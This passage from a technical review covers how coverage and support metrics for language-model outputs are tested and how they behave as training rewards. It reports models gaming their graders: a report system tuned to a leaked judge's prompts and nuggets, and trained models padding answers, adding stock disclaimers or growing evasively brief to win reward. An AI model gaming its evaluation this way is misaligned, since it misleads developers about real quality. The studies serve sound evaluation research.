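Lowering the score GPT-4 gave by a set amount took about twice as many added facts as contradictions. This partly reflects the instructions, which allowed a middle score for unverifiable details that didn't harm the reader's experience. HHEM, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, still gave 3.27 out of 5 when every sentence contained an unsupported addition. These models are now outdated, but the test design is still useful because it shows how much invented content a text can contain before a checker's score drops.

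*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) also uses graded damage. It has a model damage reference texts at several known levels of severity, then measures how closely a metric's scores follow those levels. An evaluator interested in invention should calculate this separately for each type of damage, because a strong response to omissions could otherwise hide a weak response to inventions.

Wang and colleagues tested omissions by deleting every passage that answered one of the questions in their rubric. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under another, while scores for questions that shared none of the deleted passages barely changed. But the score did not fall for seven of the 27 questions under the first judge and five under the second. A person should read these cases to see whether the answer also appears elsewhere or the judge missed the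 gap. The team planted no inventions, and their completeness score doesn't check whether content is correct, so the deletion test doesn't show whether invented answers would raise the score.

Some coverage scores miss even large omissions. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of reports on 20 questions whose answers change over time, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. One set used current information, and the other was limited to what was known by January 2025, almost a year earlier. An existing benchmark's comprehensiveness score averaged 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for the outdated ones. A model without web access had generated the benchmark's criteria, so they could not account for recent events. *DREAM* presents a rival method, but anyone can run this test on their own evaluation.

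Planted errors can also predict how a metric scores real ones. *GO FIGURE* (2020) found that metrics which gave higher scores to summaries with more planted errors did the same with real errors in summaries written by models. Passing the test was a weaker predictor than failing it, since one metric, FEQA, did well on planted errors in news summaries but not on real ones.

### A system built to suit its judge

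A scoring method may pass all these tests and still fail when developers know how it works. Dietz, Li and colleagues showed this in *Insider Knowledge* (January 2026) by altering Crucible, the report-writing system mentioned earlier. Crucible normally writes its own list of questions and answers from the documents it retrieves, finds a passage for each, and turns that passage into a sentence with a citation. Auto-ARGUE judged the reports using nuggets that human assessors had written for all 19 report requests without help from a language model.

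In one version, Crucible ran the judge's own prompts on its draft sentences and discarded those that failed. Discarding sentences that failed the citation check raised the citation support score by 18% to 20%. In another version, the researchers replaced Crucible's questions with the judge's nuggets, which raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both the prompts and the nuggets, scores for recall, citation support and two other measures reached 0.97 to 0.99.

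The near-perfect scores are an upper limit, since the team supplied the nuggets to simulate a system that could guess them all. Crucible guessed some without that help, including a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing will be easier when a language model also drafts the official list. Keeping the list secret may therefore not be enough if its items are predictable.

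Dietz and colleagues do not consider the near-perfect scores a real achievement, but some of the changes may have helped readers. When they compared an unaltered and an altered report on the same topic, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The unaltered report had more figures on court cases and settlements, while the altered one named the companies and people more clearly, and one team member trusted its citations more.

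*Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports that checking sentences with the judge's prompts raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932. Manual inspection suggested that most of the original citations had not been wrong. The check favoured passages that made the support more obvious, which is useful to readers, but Dietz, Li and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from using the same prompts for both checking and judging.

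Later results suggest that the judge could no longer distinguish good versions from better ones, so it couldn't help a developer choose between them. In one TREC 2025 track, all the Crucible versions with citation filtering scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support under Auto-ARGUE. In another track, human assessors gave versions of the system scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

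Crucible took its sentences from documents, so inventions don't explain these gains. But a system that writes freely could use a leaked list to choose which detail to invent for any item the source doesn't answer, and a grader that credits unsupported answers would reward the invention. *Insider Knowledge* recommends testing systems on platforms that keep the prompts and nuggets hidden from developers. An evaluator without such a platform can give developers one set of items for their own work and use a fresh set, graded by a different model, for the final comparison.

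### Agreement with human rankings

Developers often validate an automatic evaluation by ranking many systems with it and comparing the order with a human ranking. Kendall's τ measures the match as

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A high τ for coverage does not show that an evaluation also measures support. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, had a model grade answers from 59 runs in the RAGTIME track against automatically written questions. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the human ranking for nugget coverage, but −0.01 with the one for citation support. When the model graded the cited documents instead of the answers, the τ for citation support rose only to 0.20.

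Perfect rank agreement on coverage can hide a grader's habit of crediting invented answers if all the tested systems gain equally from it. Suppose three systems have true supported coverage of 50, 60 and 70, and a careless grader gives each 15 extra points for invented answers. Their scores are then 65, 75 and 85, and τ is 1. If a fourth system has 55 points of supported coverage and gets 35 more for invented answers, it scores 90 and ranks first. τ then falls to 0.33, although the grader is no more careless than before.

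*Insider Knowledge* reports a similar result for UMBRELA, a model judge that rates how relevant documents are to a query. Its τ with human rankings was 0.89 over the top 60 systems in an ordinary comparison, but fell to 0.63 once some systems included a model judge of their own, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Planted changes help because they create kinds of output that current systems don't yet produce. An evaluator can add inventions to one system's outputs, rank all the systems again, and see whether that system moves up.

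### What people still have to check

Human reviewers should check the planted changes first. When Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 design and write their tests, only 57% of the potential cases passed all three validity checks. About 81% of the proposed changes suited the score under test. For those, the generated text made the requested change 71% of the time, and when it did, the expected score movement almost always applied. GPT-5.2 made these judgments, and no person verified them. A reviewer should confirm that each invention appears nowhere in the source, each removed fact doesn't appear elsewhere in the output, and each paraphrase keeps the meaning.

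People also have to read ordinary outputs, because real inventions may be harder to spot than planted ones. The outputs with the highest coverage scores are a good place to look for faults the tests missed. Before seeing the grader's verdict on support, the reviewer should find the words that earned credit for each item and compare them with the source. Someone who knows the subject should also judge whether the items matter, because the scores can respond correctly to every planted change even if the list omits the most important fact.

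Reviewers make mistakes too. In *RubricAtlas*, the first author labelled 300 grading decisions without seeing what the two model judges had decided, and agreed with one judge 74% of the time and with the other 72%. The sample deliberately included many items on which the judges disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on a typical set. But the first author had helped to design the rubric, and an outside reviewer would be better placed to notice requirements that are unclear or don't belong in it.

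## What happens when a coverage score is used to train a model

A flawed score does more damage when it is used to train a model than when it is used to rank finished systems, because training changes the model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to one prompt and a grader scores them. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of prompts, the model writes whatever tends to score well, whether or not it deserves the score.

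Suppose a model wrote outputs A, B and C about the knee visit and the reward was answerability. The scores would be 0.6, 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. Training would push the model towards B and away from C. It would not encourage A, because A's score equals the average.

### Rewarding coverage alone

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a customer-support agent for a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The agent searches a knowledge base and the customer's records before it replies. The team split human operators' past replies into claims and used these to define a complete reply. However, the operators could see records the agent couldn't, and only 74.8% of their claims were fully supported by the agent's own sources. The team therefore compared rewards that counted all the operators' claims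 with rewards that counted only the verified ones. Precision here means faithfulness to the evidence the agent retrieved.

The table shows results for 500 conversations. The last column is the share of conversations in which the agent answered instead of asking a question, passing the customer to a person or ending the conversation.

| Reward | Answers flagged for hallucination | Customer's need addressed | Gave an answer |
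|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |

Training on coverage of all the claims raised an already high hallucination rate. Rewarding coverage of only the verified claims removed the incentive to repeat facts that the agent could not see, but the rate still rose above the untrained model's because the reward did not penalise other unsupported additions. The GPT-5.5 judge that flagged hallucinations also flagged answers that broke the support team's rules, so the rates include some errors that are not hallucinations.

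Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a similar pattern with two smaller models. They wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each of 4,000 training prompts, half of which came with a document. Their support score is 1 if an answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise. One mixed reward is half support and half coverage. Two others include a small bonus for answers that a judge prefers to the untrained model's, and one of these also rewards the number of supported sentences. The table shows averages over four test sets.

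| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |
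| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

Training on coverage alone roughly doubled the number of claims and produced the highest coverage (54.6%) and the fewest fully supported answers (9.7%). The coverage figures must include points from answers that contain unsupported sentences. The paper describes its main coverage figure as gated by support, which would mean that those answers score zero, but then average coverage could not exceed 9.7%.

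The extra text can be very poor. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a reward that counted only the criteria an answer met. The average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer over the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered and signed off with "Stay well!" several times in the same response. In a physics problem, a model trained the same way found the correct answer, then added a verification step that wrongly described the force field as conservative.

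### When the grader gives credit by mistake

A coverage reward also depends on the grader's ability to tell when a response meets a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the responses against the same criteria. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader gave credit that a majority of the frontier models rejected in 10.3% of its medical decisions and 19.8% of its science decisions. The stronger grader did so in 4.8% and 5.5%.

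Training made the weak grader's errors more common. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the model's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise under the weak medical grader.

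The weak grader's reward rose throughout, so a developer watching only that number would have seen steady progress. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. The model writes answers while shown the criteria, and the developer then compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the frontier models' scores peaked.

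The researchers had a model explain each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the knee visit.

| Kind of false credit | Share | Criterion | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | Gives the painkiller and the return date | Only the painkiller |
| An unstated point counts as stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient to book an X-ray | Only that there is no X-ray result yet |
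| A loose match counts as exact | 29.4% | States that the knee is swollen | That the clinician checked for swelling |

The first two kinds mainly reward omissions. The third is the most likely to reward output B, whose false statement about the swelling is on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both.

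Even under the strong grader, training raised scores on the criteria but lowered ratings of overall quality. Frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded against the medical criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the answers without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

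The criteria help explain this result, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The share of safety disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. A model can add a standard disclaimer to almost any medical answer. Compliance with criteria that ruled something out fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

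### Longer, less relevant or less supported

Training on coverage can make answers longer, fill them with material nobody needed, or add unsupported claims. Many published measures combine these effects. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness fell, but they had told judges to give a 5 to an answer with one or two incorrect claims and a 3 to an answer with three or four. Since the medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, their ratings would probably have fallen even if each claim had been as reliable as before.

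Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but they did not tend to have a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). Longer answers therefore account for much of the rise in errors.

The all-or-nothing support score that Wang and colleagues use has the same problem, because a longer answer has more claims that could be unsupported. On FACTS Grounding, where answers must be based on a supplied document, the untrained Qwen3 model's answers averaged about 9.5 claims, and 44% of them were fully supported. If each claim is supported or unsupported independently of the others, that implies 92% support per claim. After coverage training, answers averaged 28 claims. At 92% support per claim, only 8% of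 answers that long would be fully supported, but 25% were, which implies about 95% support per claim.

This calculation is rough because errors tend to cluster in certain answers, which makes long answers look more reliable than they are. It still shows that the lower score doesn't prove individual claims got worse. Wang and colleagues also report that support per claim changed much less than their other measures. On the same assumptions, though, the average answer would contain about 1.4 unsupported claims after training, up from 0.8 before.

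Ryu and colleagues count a sentence towards precision only if it is both necessary and factually correct. Precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5% after training on coverage, but that drop alone doesn't show whether unnecessary sentences or false ones increased. Their judge's ratings suggest that both did, with conciseness falling from 5.58 to 1.14 and factual correctness from 4.90 to 3.77.

Image descriptions provide a cleaner test of unsupported content. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe photographs, using a reward that included a penalty for naming absent objects, credit for naming those present, and a check on the length and variety of the text. It then removed one part of the reward at a time. A program compared the objects named in each description with annotations of the image, so these measurements did not depend on a model's judgment. The results are for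 Qwen3-VL-4B on two benchmarks.

| Version | Obj-Hal: named objects that are absent | Annotated objects found | AMBER: named objects that are absent | Annotated objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3% | 75.7% | 8.0% | 74.2% |
| Full reward | 5.8% | 75.9% | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| Without the hallucination penalty | 10.4% | 79.9% | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Without the coverage reward | 5.4% | 68.3% | 4.1% | 62.3% |
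| Without the length and variety check | 3.0% | 72.7% | 1.7% | 58.0% |

Without the hallucination penalty, the models found slightly more of the objects, but a larger share of those they named were absent. This share measures unsupported content more directly than a count of errors or an all-or-nothing score, because extra length does not automatically raise it. Length could still raise it indirectly if a model turns to less certain details after naming the obvious ones, as happened in the longer biographies described earlier.

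Without the penalty, the trained model's share of absent objects was about the same as the untrained model's on one benchmark and lower on the other, so the test doesn't show that a coverage reward makes a model hallucinate more than it did before training. Coverage was also not the only training signal in that version, which still used the image annotations to guide which words to reinforce.

The two F1 rewards that Stoianov and colleagues compared isolate a different cause, unsupported content in the reference. The rewards included the same precision term and differed only in whether the unverified operator claims counted towards coverage. Both agents gave an answer in 81.2% of conversations, but counting those claims raised the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 39.1%. Some of the gap could still come from length, because a target with more claims may encourage longer answers.

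Together, these results suggest that coverage rewards lengthen answers and increase the number of errors. They are weaker evidence that the rewards make a given claim less likely to have support. Longer answers are still a serious problem in a medical note, because the reader has to deal with every error.

### Rewarding support alone

If the reward measures only whether claims are supported, a model can raise it most easily by writing less. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, Wang and colleagues saw answer length collapse within a few training steps. They added a fixed penalty for very short answers, but the final model still made fewer than half as many claims as the untrained one.

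The loss of coverage is less certain for Qwen3. Most of the fall in its average came from biographies written from memory, where coverage dropped from 39% to under 5% after training with any of the rewards. On the other three tests, the support-only model's coverage fell only from 48% to 43%. For DeepSeek, the paper's detailed results swap the figures for the first two rewards in the table, but coverage is far below the untrained model's with either reward.

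Support-only training also hurt performance on other tasks. CL-bench uses checklists to test whether a model can apply information in the prompt. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: CL-bench | Creative writing wins | DeepSeek 8B: CL-bench | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 12.6% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
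| Support only | 9.0% | 10.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Support and coverage | 13.5% | 18.0% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 13.6% | 29.2% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Coverage only | 15.9% | 37.6% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

A model that has learned to say little will do badly on a checklist, and a judge of creative writing may prefer a fuller piece. These tests therefore show that the model still wrote briefly on tasks where brevity did not help, but not that it lost other abilities. The model trained on coverage alone may also score too high, since neither test checks support in the way the main evaluation does.

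The precision reward for support agents had the same effect, but milder. It produced the lowest hallucination rate in that comparison, but the agent addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of conversations, down from 89.0%. Stoianov and colleagues attribute the drop to shorter, more evasive replies.

The image study shows that a coverage reward does not always stop models from writing very short descriptions. When Li and colleagues removed the check on length and variety but kept the coverage reward, the models' descriptions became extremely short. Only 6.8% of the AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 36.7% under the full reward, but they also mentioned far fewer of the objects.

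### Hard and soft penalties

A support penalty is hard if one unsupported claim removes all the credit for support, or the whole reward. It is soft if the reward falls gradually as the share of unsupported claims grows. The table compares several rewards as if a model had written the three knee summaries as one group. Each number is a summary's reward minus the group's average, so training would make summaries with positive numbers more likely.

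| Reward | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported coverage | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1 if every claim has support, otherwise 0 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Half the previous rule, half supported coverage | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Supported coverage, or 0 if any claim is unsupported | +0.42 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| F1 of faithfulness and supported coverage | +0.22 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
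| Faithfulness × (0.3 + 0.7 × supported coverage) | +0.23 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Supported coverage reinforces B as much as A, and the all-or-nothing support rule reinforces C as much as A. F1 ranks A first but would still slightly reinforce B, because C lowers the group's average. A reward can therefore rank finished summaries sensibly and still teach a model to write one with four invented claims, if the other attempts in the group are worse.

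Hard penalties also fail to reward partial improvement during training. If B dropped three of its four inventions, it would still fail the all-or-nothing support rule, whereas the last rule in the table would raise its reward from 0.50 to 0.71. When every response in a group contains an unsupported claim, a hard support score gives them all 0, even if some are better than others.

Wang and colleagues recommend a softer combination, in which an answer with an unsupported sentence loses its support credit but keeps its coverage credit. The results for DeepSeek favour this approach, since an even mixture of support and coverage produced almost as many fully supported answers as support alone, with far higher coverage. The answers from this mixture had nearly as many claims as the untrained model's, so brevity can't explain the better support. For Qwen3, the same mixture raised fully supported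 answers only from 21.4% to 25.8%, well short of the 41.2% from support alone. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward that cancels coverage credit for any unsupported sentence would harm performance on other tasks, but they publish no figures for such a reward.

The last rule in the table is the core of the reward that Stoianov and colleagues finally chose. If p is precision and c is coverage of the verified claims, their full reward is

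min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × rule penalty × process penalty.

Here q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved. The team added this term because agents trained on F1 had almost stopped searching the knowledge base. The rule penalty lowers the reward when an answer breaks the support team's rules, and the process penalty lowers it for overlong or malformed output. In the final version, coverage also depends on whether the answer addresses the customer's request. An answer that covers none of the operators' claims can still earn some reward if its own claims have support, whereas F1 would give it 0.

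The team made the changes one after another.

| Reward, with each change added in turn | Answers flagged for hallucination | Customer's need addressed | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Retrieval bonus added | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Penalty for breaking the rules added | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| F1 replaced by p(0.3 + 0.7c) | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
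| Rule penalty replaced by checks based on expert feedback | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Penalty for long or malformed output added | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Replacing F1 reduced hallucinations with little effect on the other two measures. The penalty for breaking rules had a larger effect, but some of that effect is unrelated to support because the judge counts broken rules as hallucinations. The checks from expert feedback covered faults such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. They improved all three measures, which suggests that the earlier rewards left out important parts of a good answer. Results could still be sensitive to tuning. Raising the retrieval bonus from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the hallucination rate from 26.7% to 30.7%.

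Ryu and colleagues' alternative, the FORK reward, also penalises irrelevant content. A grader divides the answer into units of about one sentence and matches them to the criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which the matching units share equally, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer. If Nᵢ is 1 for a necessary unit and Cᵢ is 1 for a factually correct one, precision over n units is

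P = (N₁C₁ + N₂C₂ + … + N_nC_n) / n.

FORK combines P with coverage of the criteria, R, in a weighted harmonic mean, (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where a β above 1 gives coverage more weight. For the padded version of output B, P is 16/20 when it measures ordinary support, which gives an F1 of 0.77. If the grader marks the ten trivial claims as unnecessary, P falls to 6/20 and the FORK reward with β = 1 is 0.43, so the padding lowers the score instead of raising it.

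The table compares rewards on medical questions. The two general criteria in the third row require an answer to be necessary and factually correct. For the preference reward, a grader chose between the trained model's answer and the untrained model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
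| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Adding two criteria to a long list hardly changed the model's behaviour, whereas FORK more than doubled precision. With β at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage of the ordinary reward (35.8%) and kept precision at 49.0%. Averaging precision and coverage instead of using F1 gave higher precision (55.3%) but lower coverage (26.2%). Answers from the FORK-trained model were rated 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 before training and 3.77 after training on coverage. The main benefit of FORK was therefore more complete answers without most of the loss in correctness caused by training on coverage.

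The reward formula may matter less than how the training program uses it. Li and colleagues' hallucination score combines both types of penalty, with 70% of its weight on the share of named objects that are absent from the image and 30% on whether any are absent. When they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on the full reward with ordinary GRPO, 10.3% of the objects it named on Obj-Hal were absent, the same as before training. The share fell to 5.8% only when the program also compared the model's probability for each word with and without the image annotations, and reinforced well-supported words more strongly.

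None of these experiments changes only the hardness of the penalty. Wang and colleagues add coverage to a hard support score, and the other teams mostly compare soft rewards with one another. In the medical-advice experiments that compared ProRubric with a simple sum, giving partial rather than all-or-nothing credit for groups of criteria made little difference. The evidence favours rewarding support and coverage together, but it doesn't establish that a soft penalty is always better.

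### From model graders to real customers

Most of these results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading commercial models. Larger models might have less need to invent details, or they might find better ways to exploit a reward. Models also produced most of the training scores and judged most of the results. In some cases one model did both, as GPT-5.5 did for the support agent. Its hallucination flags agreed only modestly with human reviewers' labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.38). Some of the disagreement arose because the reviewers could see more records and their software had corrupted currency symbols. But a manual check also found 103 substantive errors that GPT-5.5 had missed in 1,025 answers.

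The support agent is the main exception on both counts. It used a model with 27 billion parameters, and Stoianov and colleagues tested it on real customers. For eight days, they randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations each to the trained agent and the company's existing bot. The trained agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the existing bot, and operator time per customer was 30.4% lower. Closing a conversation doesn't prove that the customer got what they needed, but the share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours was also lower, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%. Support specialists found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments.

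The old bot followed fixed procedures, and the new agent had different tools and a revised knowledge base, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward. A separate nine-day trial offers a closer comparison, between the final agent and one that had learned by imitating GPT-5.5's replies. Human assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each agent and found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitating agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's.

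That trial also included an agent whose reward favoured the structure, tone and level of detail of operators' replies. A GPT-5.5 judge that compared answers with model replies for each type of request chose this agent over the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But with real customers, this agent closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final one.
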